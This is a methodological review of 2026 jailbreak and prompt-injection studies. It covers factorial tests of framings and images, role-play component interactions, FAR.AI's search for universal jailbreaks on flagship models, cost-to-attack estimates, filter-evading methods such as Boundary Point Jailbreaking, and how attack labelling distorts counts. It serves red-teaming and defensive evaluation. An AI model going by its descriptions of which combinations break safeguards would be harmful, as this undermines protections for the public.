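*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a full factorial design to test 16 models that accept images as well as text. It combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of accompanying image, and two ways of delivering the instruction (as ordinary text or as text inside an image), for 16,320 cases per model and 261,120 responses in total. GPT-5 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success. Average success rates ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. Using GPT-5 to judge its own responses may have biased the scores, but in a comparison with human experts, its scores gave a success rate only 0.3 percentage points higher than theirs.

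Framing had a larger effect than the image or the delivery, with a gap of more than 40 points between the strongest and weakest framings. All five kinds of image raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points over no image, and pictures of authorisation documents raised it most. Blank images, random noise and nature photographs added at most 2.2 points, so the content of the image seems to matter more than its presence. Instructions inside an image succeeded less often than ordinary text (40.6% against 50.7%), partly because models sometimes failed to read them, but excluding misunderstood instructions narrowed the gap only slightly.

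These are separate effects, each averaged over all values of the other factors. Wang and colleagues do not report whether a particular framing becomes more effective with a particular image, or whether either depends on how the instruction arrives, and readers cannot work this out from the averages. Suppose a story framing succeeds 90% of the time with an image of an identity card and never with an image of a workplace, while an academic framing does the opposite. Both framings and both images would average 45%, the same as if all four combinations succeeded 45% of the time.

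The full grid would make these interactions fairly easy to estimate. For every model, each of the 30 combinations of framing and image has 544 responses, enough to measure its success rate to within about 4 percentage points. However, every request in the main grid is framed and includes a relevant image. Researchers could use it to test whether the difference between two framings changes with the image, but not whether a framing and an image together beat each of them alone. The second test would also require plain requests, with and without images.

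Wang and colleagues offer a smaller version with 1,500 cases. It reproduces the full version's overall success rates well, with an average difference of 0.79 points, but it would be a poor tool for finding interactions because it has an average of only 25 cases for each of the 60 combinations of framing, image and delivery.

The study does show that the effects differ between models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an academic framing succeeded in 91.4% of cases and a framing that assigns the model a system role in 0.7%. On GLM-4.6V, the rates were 84.7% and 79.6%. This is an interaction too, between framing and model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) formally tests for a similar interaction in attacks that place harmful instructions in different parts of the data about an AI agent's tools. Adding a term for the interaction between model and placement improved the fit of a log-odds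 model by 1351.5, on a scale where chance alone would give about 26. Averaged over all models, placement made almost no difference, because placements that helped the attack on some models hindered it on others.

### Measuring interactions between parts of a role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, directly report interactions between parts of an attack. They divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of the three parts, including none, on four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They kept the wording and order of each part the same whenever it appeared. The tests used four role-plays, with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

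Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points. The interaction between the two parts accounted for 35.0 of those points, so the scenario added only about 3 points without the closing instructions. A tester who tried the scenario alone would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

The pair probably beats the stricter baseline as well. Trying the scenario and the closing instructions in turn can succeed on at most a + b of the requests. With an interaction of 35.0 points, the pair succeeds on more than a + b whenever the models answer fewer than 35% of plain requests.

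With a persona present, the interaction between the same two parts was −9.2 points, with a wide margin of error. The persona may have some of the same effects as the other parts. Alternatively, the success rate with the persona and one other part may already have been so high that adding the remaining part could raise it only slightly. An analysis on the log-odds scale would help separate these explanations. In either case, the effect of a pair can depend on a third technique, which a study of pairs alone would miss.

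Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for this dependence inside the models. Leaving the prompts unchanged, they edited the models' internal states just before the response began, shifting them towards the average state for prompts without a given part. Without a persona, removing the influence of the scenario or the closing instructions reduced harmful answers in all four models. With a persona, the effect varied between models and almost disappeared in Qwen3-14B. The edits were imprecise, since the one for the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B. The results still suggest that the models process the same words differently depending on the rest of the role-play.

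## Large-scale testing of combined attacks on 2026 models

Most of the controlled experiments on combined attacks used small or older models. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies. They counted how many combinations in a large sample reliably break each model, and estimated what an attacker would pay to find one. They did not measure whether a combination works better than its parts, as the controlled experiments did.

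### A sample of 1,500 combinations

Timm and colleagues could run only a tiny share of the more than 100 million valid variants. They drew 1,000, spread evenly across the 23 core strategies, with the augmentations, the transformation and the follow-up chosen at random. One experienced red-teamer wrote another 500 by hand, also spread evenly across the core strategies. The red-teamer chose personas, encodings and follow-ups that tend to work in practice and left out techniques that seemed likely to underperform.

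The researchers tested the variants with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical content that is harmful whatever the reason for asking, and half openly state a harmful aim. Sending every variant with every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so they screened the variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

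| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes 60,000 prompts per model, and only the variants that pass it need further testing. It seldom discards a good variant by chance, since one that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

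A variant that passes the third stage in at least one domain counts as a "universal" jailbreak. This is weaker than the usual meaning of the word, because a variant that works on 54 of the 72 cyber requests and on nothing else qualifies.

### Two weak models and two strong ones

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
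|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Newer versions are not always safer. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

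Finding no jailbreaks in a random sample of 1,000 variants puts the true share below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In a space of 100 million variants, 0.3% is still 300,000 jailbreaks. The result shows that an attacker who picks combinations at random will have a hard time jailbreaking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether a working combination exists.

Part of the difference between models probably comes from filters that act before the model generates anything. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests with no attack applied, Fable 5's filter blocked all of them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of the biological requests but none of the cyber requests, and biology is the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on either model. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, blocked hardly any plain chemical requests before generation and still had no universal jailbreak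 in chemistry, so its protection there must come mainly from the model itself or from later checks.

### What the judge does to the 75% threshold

The automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. These errors have a large effect near a high threshold, since a variant needs a true success rate of about 98% to reach an expected measured rate of 75%.

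The judge was worst in biology, where it missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. At that rate, a variant that succeeded on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the test. Ten of the expert's variants passed in biology on Grok 4.3, so the judge must detect some attacks' successes much more reliably than it does on average, perhaps because strong attacks produce more explicit answers. Even so, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in cyber, where the judge missed only 11.4% of real jailbreaks.

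The overall miss rate may also be too low. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers deliberately checked roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had marked as successful jailbreaks and as failed ones. Human reviewers found real jailbreaks in 58 of the roughly 206 responses marked as failed. In an ordinary run, where most attacks may fail, such misses would make up a larger share of all real jailbreaks than in this balanced sample.

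All this suggests that the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too low. This undercounting probably affects the ranking much less. Reviewers read 100 random responses each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no jailbreak that the judge had missed.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

The simplest cost estimate divides the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries candidates in random order, tests each on 8 requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 requests to confirm that they are reliable. In outline,

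cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy.

A sample of 103 attempts is just large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. Screening avoids most of these attempts. If one candidate in ten passes the screen, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts, instead of 103.

The redundancy factor corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. Two variants count as similar if they share many of their techniques. For example, a variant made of A, B and C and another made of B, C and D share two of their four techniques, so their similarity is 0.5. Ten minor variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated jailbreaks, so they raise the estimated cost.

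In the four domains where random search found universal jailbreaks, this cost model gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screening, an attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The exact figures depend on such assumptions, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, while the attacker model gives $206. The lower figure is probably the simple average. The post also says the $58 attack drew harmful information "across every domain we tested", which goes further than the study. A jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count towards the $58 figure, and none of the Grok 4.5 jailbreaks passed the threshold in biology.

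All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend. The lower limit for models with no universal jailbreak is about $14,200 in every case, including Grok 4.5 on biology, so it cannot be used to rank the strong models.

### Random and expert selection

The expert found far more universal jailbreaks than random search, even though the expert pool was half the size. Per variant, the expert's success rate was about 12 times as high on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as high on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of the expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains.

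This comparison changed several things at once. The expert chose better techniques, dropped poor ones, and decided which to combine. Even if techniques did not interact, so that each raised or lowered the success rate by a fixed amount whatever else was in the prompt, an expert who knew those amounts would easily beat random search.

The random variants may also have combined too many augmentations. If each of the 21 augmentations had an even chance of inclusion, random variants contained 10.5 on average, more than a person would normally use in an attack. Some of the expert's advantage could then come from using fewer augmentations.

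The 75% threshold also magnifies the gap. Variants below it aren't counted, so a modest improvement across many variants, such as from 70% of requests to 76%, can turn a handful of universal jailbreaks into hundreds. The expert also reused a small set of effective techniques, so the 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are evidence of a serious weakness, but many are probably too similar to count as separate weaknesses.

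Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. Grok and Gemini did badly against the expert's variants in largely the same domains where they did badly against random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten averages, one for each model in each of the five domains. Because the correlation only compares domain averages, the expert could still have broken individual requests that no random variant broke.

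Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports on a Capital One system that learned from its own results which tactics and requests to combine. It more than doubled the success rate of random combination on three open-weight models. Some of the gain may come from favouring easier requests, but the system also succeeded on a wider range of requests than random combination did, so it was not just repeating a few easy cases.

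### What marginal lift measures

Timm and colleagues define a technique's "marginal lift" as the success rate of random variants with the technique minus the rate of those without it. Because the software added techniques independently, variants with a persona and variants without one should contain about the same mix of everything else, so the difference between their success rates is a fair estimate of what a persona adds on average. The five techniques that the expert favoured most strongly all had positive lifts, while five that the expert never used had lifts near or below zero.

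Like any main effect, a lift can hide an interaction. Take two techniques that each appear in half of the variants, independently of each other, and two imaginary models:

| Techniques in the variant | Success rate on model 1 | Success rate on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 10% | 20% |
| B only | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

Techniques A and B each have a lift of 10 points on both models. On model 1, neither technique has any effect without the other. On model 2, each adds 10 points whether or not the other is used. A developer who saw only the lifts could not tell the models apart, even though blocking either technique would remove the whole effect on model 1 and only half of it on model 2.

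FAR.AI could probably separate such cases with the responses it already has. For any pair of augmentations, the random pool should contain variants with both, only the first, only the second, and neither. If each augmentation had an even chance of inclusion, each group would have about 250 variants, enough to estimate the interaction with roughly twice the margin of error of a single lift. About ten of the 210 pairs would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the researchers would need to confirm the strongest interactions on new variants.

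Timm and colleagues also found that three techniques helped almost everywhere on Grok and Gemini, while the lift from three others varied by model or domain. A technique's average lift is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against a particular model.

### No test of the techniques alone

Timm and colleagues advise developers to test combinations as well as individual jailbreaks, arguing that jailbreaks "often become more effective when multiple techniques are combined". Their experiment does not test this claim because it has no arm that tests each technique alone.

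The only baseline is the plain request, repeated up to ten times. At least one attempt succeeded for 15 of the 360 requests on Grok 4.5, for one each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for none on Fable 5. The attacks clearly raised the success rate on the two weaker models. But each variant contains a core strategy that could have been tested as an attack on its own, and the results don't rule out that a few strong core strategies produced most of the successes.

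The missing comparison, sending all 67 techniques through the first stage one at a time, would have taken 2,680 prompts per model, less than 5% of what that stage already used. Testing just the 23 core strategies this way would have taken 920 prompts per model and still shown whether the additions help.

The advice still makes sense because attackers do combine techniques, and combinations broke two flagship models hundreds of times. A developer who never tests combinations is ignoring attacks known to work. However, the study cannot show how many of those failures a much smaller set of single-technique tests would have caught.

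Better evidence on that point comes from studies with separate baselines, such as the 2023 study in which Wei and colleagues measured the gains, and the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested combined text-and-image attacks, which averaged a 95.48% success rate on five models with up to ten attempts per request. In a smaller test of 50 requests on GPT-5, they reached 86% with one layer of techniques, 98% with two and 100% with three. The third layer added only one successful request, and even the one-layer attack pairs a text technique with an image technique, so this test has no single-technique baseline either.

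### Why pairwise tests seem to disagree

In FAR.AI's tests, 77% of an expert's combinations reliably broke Grok 4.5, whereas Bugnot and colleagues found that at most 14% of their pairs beat both parts. These results are compatible because FAR.AI checks whether a combination's success rate reaches a fixed threshold, while the pairwise test compares a pair with each of its parts. If a core strategy works on 90% of requests alone and on 80% with a persona added, the combination counts as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's threshold but as a loss in the pairwise test. A pair that raises the success rate from 16% to 20% counts as a gain in the pairwise test, but FAR.AI's first stage would almost always discard it.

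FAR.AI's software assembles a prompt from components, which should leave more of the techniques intact than the pairwise study's successive rewrites did. FAR.AI's attacks can also contain many more than two techniques.

Skill in choosing combinations may also explain some of the difference between the studies. In FAR.AI's random pool, the closest equivalent to blind chaining, 93.7% of combinations failed on Grok 4.5 and 98.2% failed on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both studies are consistent with most combinations being poor and a person who knows the techniques being able to pick out the good ones. The studies also tested different models, and the effect of a technique varies so much between models that the percentages should not be expected to carry over from GPT-4 Turbo to Grok 4.5.

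An experiment could show how much of this comes from choosing good techniques and how much from interactions between them. It would remove one technique at a time from the expert's 500 variants and run the shortened versions on the same requests. If removing a technique usually lowered the success rate by more than that technique adds to a bare core strategy, the expert would be exploiting interactions. If the drop were about the same, the expert would just be good at choosing techniques.

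### Results for newer models

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models. Its published results are from July and predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes both models. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan estimates that a single jailbreak attempt against Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical weapons figure is 1.4%.

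These are success rates per attempt and cannot be converted into counts of universal jailbreaks. Over twenty independent attempts, a rate of 5.7% would give about a 69% chance of at least one success, and 1.4% would give about a 25% chance. The figures also pool single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show whether combined attacks did better than simple ones.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

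A model that complies may still give a worse answer than it would to an ordinary question. Timm and colleagues check that a response is specific and relevant and contains at least half of the harmful content they expect, but not that it is correct. They take their lists of expected content from another model's answers, which could also contain mistakes. If complicated attacks make a model less accurate, success rates would exaggerate what an attacker gains from combining techniques.

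Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. They put harmless science questions with known answers, mostly about biology, into the jailbreaks and compared the accuracy with that on the same questions asked normally:

loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak) / (accuracy without it).

For every jailbreak and for the normal questions, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Most of that loss came from one of the five tests, on multi-step DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, the loss was between zero and about 6%.

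Much of the difference between models comes from whether they can read the prompt. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. The encoded combinations that failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo but worked on GPT-4 followed the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues classify 17 of the 28 jailbreaks as using two or more mechanisms. The study does not compare these with the other 11, so it does not show how much loss combining mechanisms causes in itself. Prompt length is the nearest available substitute for the number of mechanisms. Jailbreaks that added more text caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, both among ciphers and among other attacks. But length is a rough measure, because a single elaborate cipher can add thousands of tokens, while a persona and a claim of authority may add a few dozen.

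The size of the accuracy loss matters when a combination is only slightly more successful than a single technique. Suppose a combination succeeds on 30% of requests but reduces accuracy by a third, while a single technique succeeds on 25% with no loss. Weighted by accuracy, the combination scores 20% and the single technique 25%. If the loss were 7.7%, the combination would score almost 28%. So on the strongest models, lower quality cancels out only small gains from combining techniques.

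Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out 30 biology research tasks under nine jailbreaks, searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Its scores fell by 40% on average. The agents often lapsed from the cipher into plain text, which a monitor could have caught, so an attacker who kept them in cipher throughout might have got worse results. But a more skilled attacker might have adapted the jailbreaks better.

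The jailbreak that best combined evasion with accuracy, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses a single mechanism rather than a combination of attacks. Software repeatedly tests a filter and adjusts a string of text until the string gets past it. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, the jailbreak got past Anthropic's filter in 92% to 100% of cases on three models and reduced their accuracy on the science questions by less than 5%. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a live target in this way, so its clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not cover such methods.

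## What one label per attack does to the counts

Timm and colleagues could calculate a lift for every technique because their software recorded all the techniques in each attack. A single-label scheme keeps only one of them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assign each attack to whichever of 17 mechanisms is "dominant". Their reasons are that this rule prevents overlapping labels, helps different people classify attacks in the same way, and makes mechanisms easier to compare across releases of the benchmark.

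Clean categories also help show what to credit for a success. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present an automated attacker for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They want classes of technique that do not overlap, so that each success can be credited unambiguously. But an attack can belong to several classes even when the classes themselves are separate. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, labels stretches of text and gives an attack every class that appears in it. The survey compares this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can contain several elements.

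### An invented example

Suppose that testers make 1,000 attempts on a model with two techniques, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Techniques used | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| B alone | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Both | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The dataset allows one label per attempt, and the annotators decide to label the combined attempts "A".

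| Label | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| B | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The overall success rate is still 12%, so checking it would not reveal a problem. But the combination's 40% success rate no longer appears in the counts, even though it produced two thirds of all successes.

The second table also leaves out a third of the uses of B. The testers used B in 600 attempts, but the table shows 400. A developer using the table to decide which techniques to train against would underestimate how common B is.

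The remaining error is in the credit for successes, since A receives all 80 that came from the combination. Let a be the success rate of A alone, c the rate of the combination, and w the share of combined attempts among those labelled "A". Then

labelled rate of A = a + w(c − a).

In the example, this is 5% + 1/3 × 35%, or 16.7%. The label overstates the risk of A alone when the combination works better than A, and understates it when the combination works worse. If all 200 combined attempts had failed, A's recorded rate would be 3.3%. Bugnot and colleagues found that techniques interfered with or cancelled each other in most of the pairs they tested, so understatement may be the more common error in data from automatic chains.

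The 5% success rate for B is correct for attempts that used B alone, but 16.7% of all attempts that used B succeeded. A reader who takes 5% as the risk from attacks involving B would underestimate it by more than two thirds.

The labelled rates are correct if no attempt combines techniques. A's rate is also correct if the combination succeeds as often as A alone, but the table would still omit 200 uses of B.

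In the original data, A and B are equally common and equally successful. They differ in the second table only because the annotators labelled the combined attempts "A". If they had labelled them "B", the ranking would be reversed. If they had labelled half of them "A" and half "B", with equal success in both halves, A and B would both have a success rate of 12%, and the choice of technique would seem to make no difference.

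### Forecasts when attackers change their methods

Labelled rates also give poor forecasts. Suppose attackers notice that the combination works and use it in 800 of their next 1,000 attempts, with 100 attempts each for A alone and B alone. If the three success rates stay the same, 33% of attempts will succeed. A developer with only the labelled rates would expect 900 attempts labelled "A" and 100 labelled "B", and would forecast 15.5%. If attackers instead stopped combining A and B and used each alone 500 times, the true rate would be 5% and the forecast would be 10.8%.

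Large changes of this kind are plausible. Damianakis and Psounis compared attack templates from 13 benchmarks with templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people repeatedly attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the competition templates. The shares were 29% and 67% for social engineering, and 35% and 76% for text formatted to look as if it came from a trusted source. Some of the difference may come from the email setting. The shares also describe what people tried, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. Still, a forecast based on the benchmarks' mix of techniques would have been badly wrong about what these attackers did.

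### How many labels a single-label scheme loses

If N attacks have an average of m true labels each, there are mN labels in total. A single-label scheme records N, so the share it keeps is

share kept ≤ N / (mN) = 1/m.

If each attempt gets one label, the data keeps at most 1/m of the true labels, where m is the average number of true labels per attempt. In the invented example, the 1,000 attempts have 1,200 true labels, so m is 1.2 and the data keeps at most 83% of them. The share is smaller if annotators sometimes choose a label that does not apply.

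Real attacks often belong to more than one class. The class shares that Damianakis and Psounis report add up to about 1.9 classes per benchmark template, so one label per template would keep at most 52% of the class labels. Competition attacks average about 3.3 classes, so one label would keep at most 31%. In these data, single labels would therefore lose the most information about attackers who faced a live defence.

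The undercount can also be very uneven across classes, depending on how annotators interpret "dominant". Of the 252 benchmark templates with obfuscation, only four have no other class. If annotators considered another class dominant in the other 248, a single-label table would show four uses of obfuscation. If they always considered obfuscation dominant, the table would show all 252 but undercount each of the other classes.

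The same formula applies to harm labels. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, asked ten experts to mark every applicable harm category for 15,063 prompts and responses. A majority vote left 24,034 labels, or about 1.6 per item, so allowing only one label per item would keep at most 63% of them. The true average may be higher, because the vote drops any category that only a minority of the experts noticed.

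Missing harm labels make accurate filters score lower than they should. When the chatbot in the detective-novel example outputs the last chapter, the response is both a spoiler and a copyright violation. If the dataset records only the copyright violation, a filter that detects both has one correct answer marked wrong. On Kou and colleagues' data, a perfect filter would output 24,034 correct labels, but at most 15,063 could match a single-label answer key. Its measured precision, the share of its labels that match the key, would be no higher than 63%. A filter that found only the most obvious harm in each item could score 100%.

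Full labelling is expensive, so Kou and colleagues keep one label for each of their 88,762 training items and fully label only the evaluation data. This seems a sensible way to divide a limited budget. Training methods can partly make up for missing labels, but missing labels in the evaluation data affect every comparison based on it.

### Twelve techniques and 66 pairs

With k techniques, there are k(k − 1)/2 unordered pairs, so twelve techniques form 66. If one tester tries each of the twelve alone and another tries every pair, one label per attempt could give both testers a table with entries for all twelve techniques, even though only the second tested any pairs. Full coverage of single techniques therefore doesn't show how many pairs were tested. Software engineers measure pair coverage separately, as part of t-way coverage.

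This limits what readers can conclude from published coverage figures. Maple and colleagues include at least one attack from each of the eight categories in their taxonomy, but readers cannot tell from the labels how many of the 28 pairs of categories the attacks combine. AutoPI found successful attacks for more than 90% of 34 techniques on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. The 34 techniques form 561 pairs. Each attack is meant to use one specific form of one technique, and although some attacks combine several, Damianakis and Psounis leave deliberate combination to future work.

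Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, use a 24-cell grid to check what benchmarks cover. Each type of attack belongs in one cell, according to the attacker's target and the layer of defence the attack bypasses. Five cells are empty, and two of these could be filled only by attacks that bypass two layers at once. Elsewhere, the grid has no separate place for combinations. Persuasion and obfuscation are different columns, for instance, so a benchmark could fill both without testing a persuasive message in disguised text.

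Iyer and colleagues found that three major benchmarks together fill at most six of the 24 cells. This finding helps identify large gaps, but filling the other 18 cells would not show that anyone had tested the layers in combination.

### Counting the same attack twice

Recording every label risks overcounting instead. In the invented example, A and B would each have 600 attempts and 100 successes under a multi-label scheme. Adding the categories gives 1,200 attempts and 200 successes, although the testers made only 1,000 attempts and had 120 successes. Dividing the 200 successes by the true number of attempts would give a success rate of 20% instead of 12%.

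The rows of the attack-family table in the Rome data add up to 2,457 conversations and 330 successes, but Giarrusso and colleagues collected only 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Dividing 330 by 1,364 would give a success rate of 24.2%, but the true rate is 13.6%.

Dividing 330 by 2,457 gives 13.4%, which is close to the correct figure only because successful and failed conversations had similar numbers of labels. In the invented example, successful attempts have more labels than failed ones, and the same calculation gives 16.7% when the correct figure is 12%.

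Harm categories can cause double counting too. Timm and colleagues note that their jailbreak counts for separate domains add up to more than the overall total, because some jailbreaks work in several domains. They count each jailbreak once when they calculate the overall cost of finding one.

Even a correct multi-label count can hide a combination. A and B each have a success rate of 16.7%, and neither figure reveals that attempts with both succeeded 40% of the time. A report therefore needs the number of unique attacks, the count for each category, and a co-occurrence table, which shows how often each pair of labels appears on the same attack. For the invented example, with successes included, the table is:

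| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 600 | 80 of 200 |
| B | 80 of 200 | 100 of 600 |

The diagonal cells give the total for each technique, and the other cells give the attempts that used both. These cells and the unique total of 120 successes in 1,000 attempts are enough to recover the original data. Subtracting the shared cell from A's total leaves 20 successes in 400 attempts for A alone.

Subtraction works less well when an attack combines three or more techniques. The cell for A and B would include attempts that also used C, and a table of pairs cannot separate them. The median benchmark template that Damianakis and Psounis labelled contains three techniques, so this would come up often. Publishing all the labels for each attack solves the problem, because readers can then count any combination.

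Co-occurrence tables should also include the underlying counts. Kou and colleagues report the probability that one harm label appears given that another does. In the invented example, the probability of B given A is 33%, but one attack out of three would also give 33%, and that figure would be much less reliable.

Such a table can also guide new tests. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes recording attacks by their components and treating unseen combinations as hypotheses for red-teamers to test. Some empty cells will turn out to be impossible, but others will be attacks that no one has tried.

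### Why complete labels do not prove an interaction

Even with every label recorded, the invented data do not prove that A and B strengthen each other. Suppose that attacks on easy requests succeed half the time, whether they use A, B or both, and attacks on other requests never succeed. If 160 of the 200 combined attempts used easy requests, 80 would succeed, or 40%. If only 40 of the 400 attempts with A alone used easy requests, 20 would succeed, or 5%, and the same could be true for B. These results would match the original table even though combining the techniques has no effect.

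Attackers who choose their own techniques can easily create such patterns. Skilled testers may use more combinations and also write better prompts. The bias can go the other way if testers start with something simple and add techniques only when it fails, because they would then use most of their combinations on the hardest requests.

The students in Rome chose their own techniques, and their tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to make the model break an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 13.6% across all tasks. A technique that students used mainly on that task would look effective regardless of how much it contributed.

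Giarrusso and colleagues report that the most effective pair of techniques in their data was prefix injection, which usually dictates how the answer must begin, and objective juxtaposition, which mixes legitimate aims with harmful ones. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. A single-label scheme would have lost this result, so the full labels are better. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* cites the pair among its evidence that techniques can be combined, and concludes that "attackers win by recombining components".

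The counts only weakly support that conclusion. With only 20 conversations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Prefix injection also succeeded in 19 of the roughly 61 combined attacks that included it (31.1%). When the 20 conversations with objective juxtaposition are left out, it succeeded in 13 of about 41 (32%). The pair therefore did no better than prefix injection combined with other techniques, and prefix injection may account for most of the pair's success.

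Some datasets lack the examples needed to isolate the effect of one technique. Only four benchmark templates use obfuscation with no other class, so their success records could show little about what obfuscation does by itself. A larger collection that combined techniques in the same way would have the same problem.

The order of testing can also affect the results. AutoPI normally stops at its first success on each scenario and tries obfuscation near the end. If two techniques would both break a scenario, AutoPI credits the earlier one and tries the later one only on scenarios where every earlier technique failed. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the credited techniques depend partly on this order. Their software can also continue after a success, which would remove this bias but require many more attempts.

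To measure an interaction, testers have to control which techniques are applied to which requests. For the Rome pair, a small full factorial design would be enough to start with, using the same tasks and number of attempts in all four conditions.

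## Single-label and multi-label schemes in published datasets

Researchers can measure what a single label leaves out only with data in which annotators marked every category that applies. Kou and colleagues produced such data for harms, and Giarrusso and colleagues produced it for attack techniques. Other recent projects still keep one label per item, and some use that data to train a model that can output several.

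### Harm labels

Kou and colleagues relabelled part of some public single-label collections of harmful text, using 15 categories adapted from OpenAI's usage policy. In one example, a user hates a neighbour and wants to hurt him without getting caught. This falls under hateful or violent content, physical harm and deceptive activity, so an annotator limited to one label would have to drop two.

Relabelling affected some categories much more than others. In Q-A, a collection of user prompts, the changes were especially clear in the counts for hateful or violent content and for physical harm. A likely reason is that threats and injuries often accompany another offence that an annotator would name first.

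It is less clear how many labels a single-label scheme would lose overall. The average of about 1.6 labels per item, which implies a loss of about 37%, is based on a reported total of 15,063 fully labelled items, but the paper's table of dataset sizes lists only 10,000. If all 24,034 labels belong to those 10,000 items, the average is 2.4 and the loss is 58%.

One of the 15 categories is "None of the above". A harmless item should have only this label, so harmless items lower the average number of labels per item. If a fifth of the 15,063 items were harmless, the harmful ones would average about 1.74 labels each.

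However, annotators who can give a prompt several labels sometimes give it too many. For example, a question about whether a famous singer used to be a stripper is labeled as adult content, illegal activity, and hateful or violent content, but the illegal activity label is hard to justify. A single-label scheme would therefore lose some labels that a stricter annotator would not have given.

The choice of annotators may matter too. Kou and colleagues recruited 16 men from the same country, all with some training in machine learning and most of them not native speakers of English. The researchers argue that gender is unlikely to affect the labels, which seems plausible for malware but less so for harassment or sexual content.

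### Detector rankings under full labels

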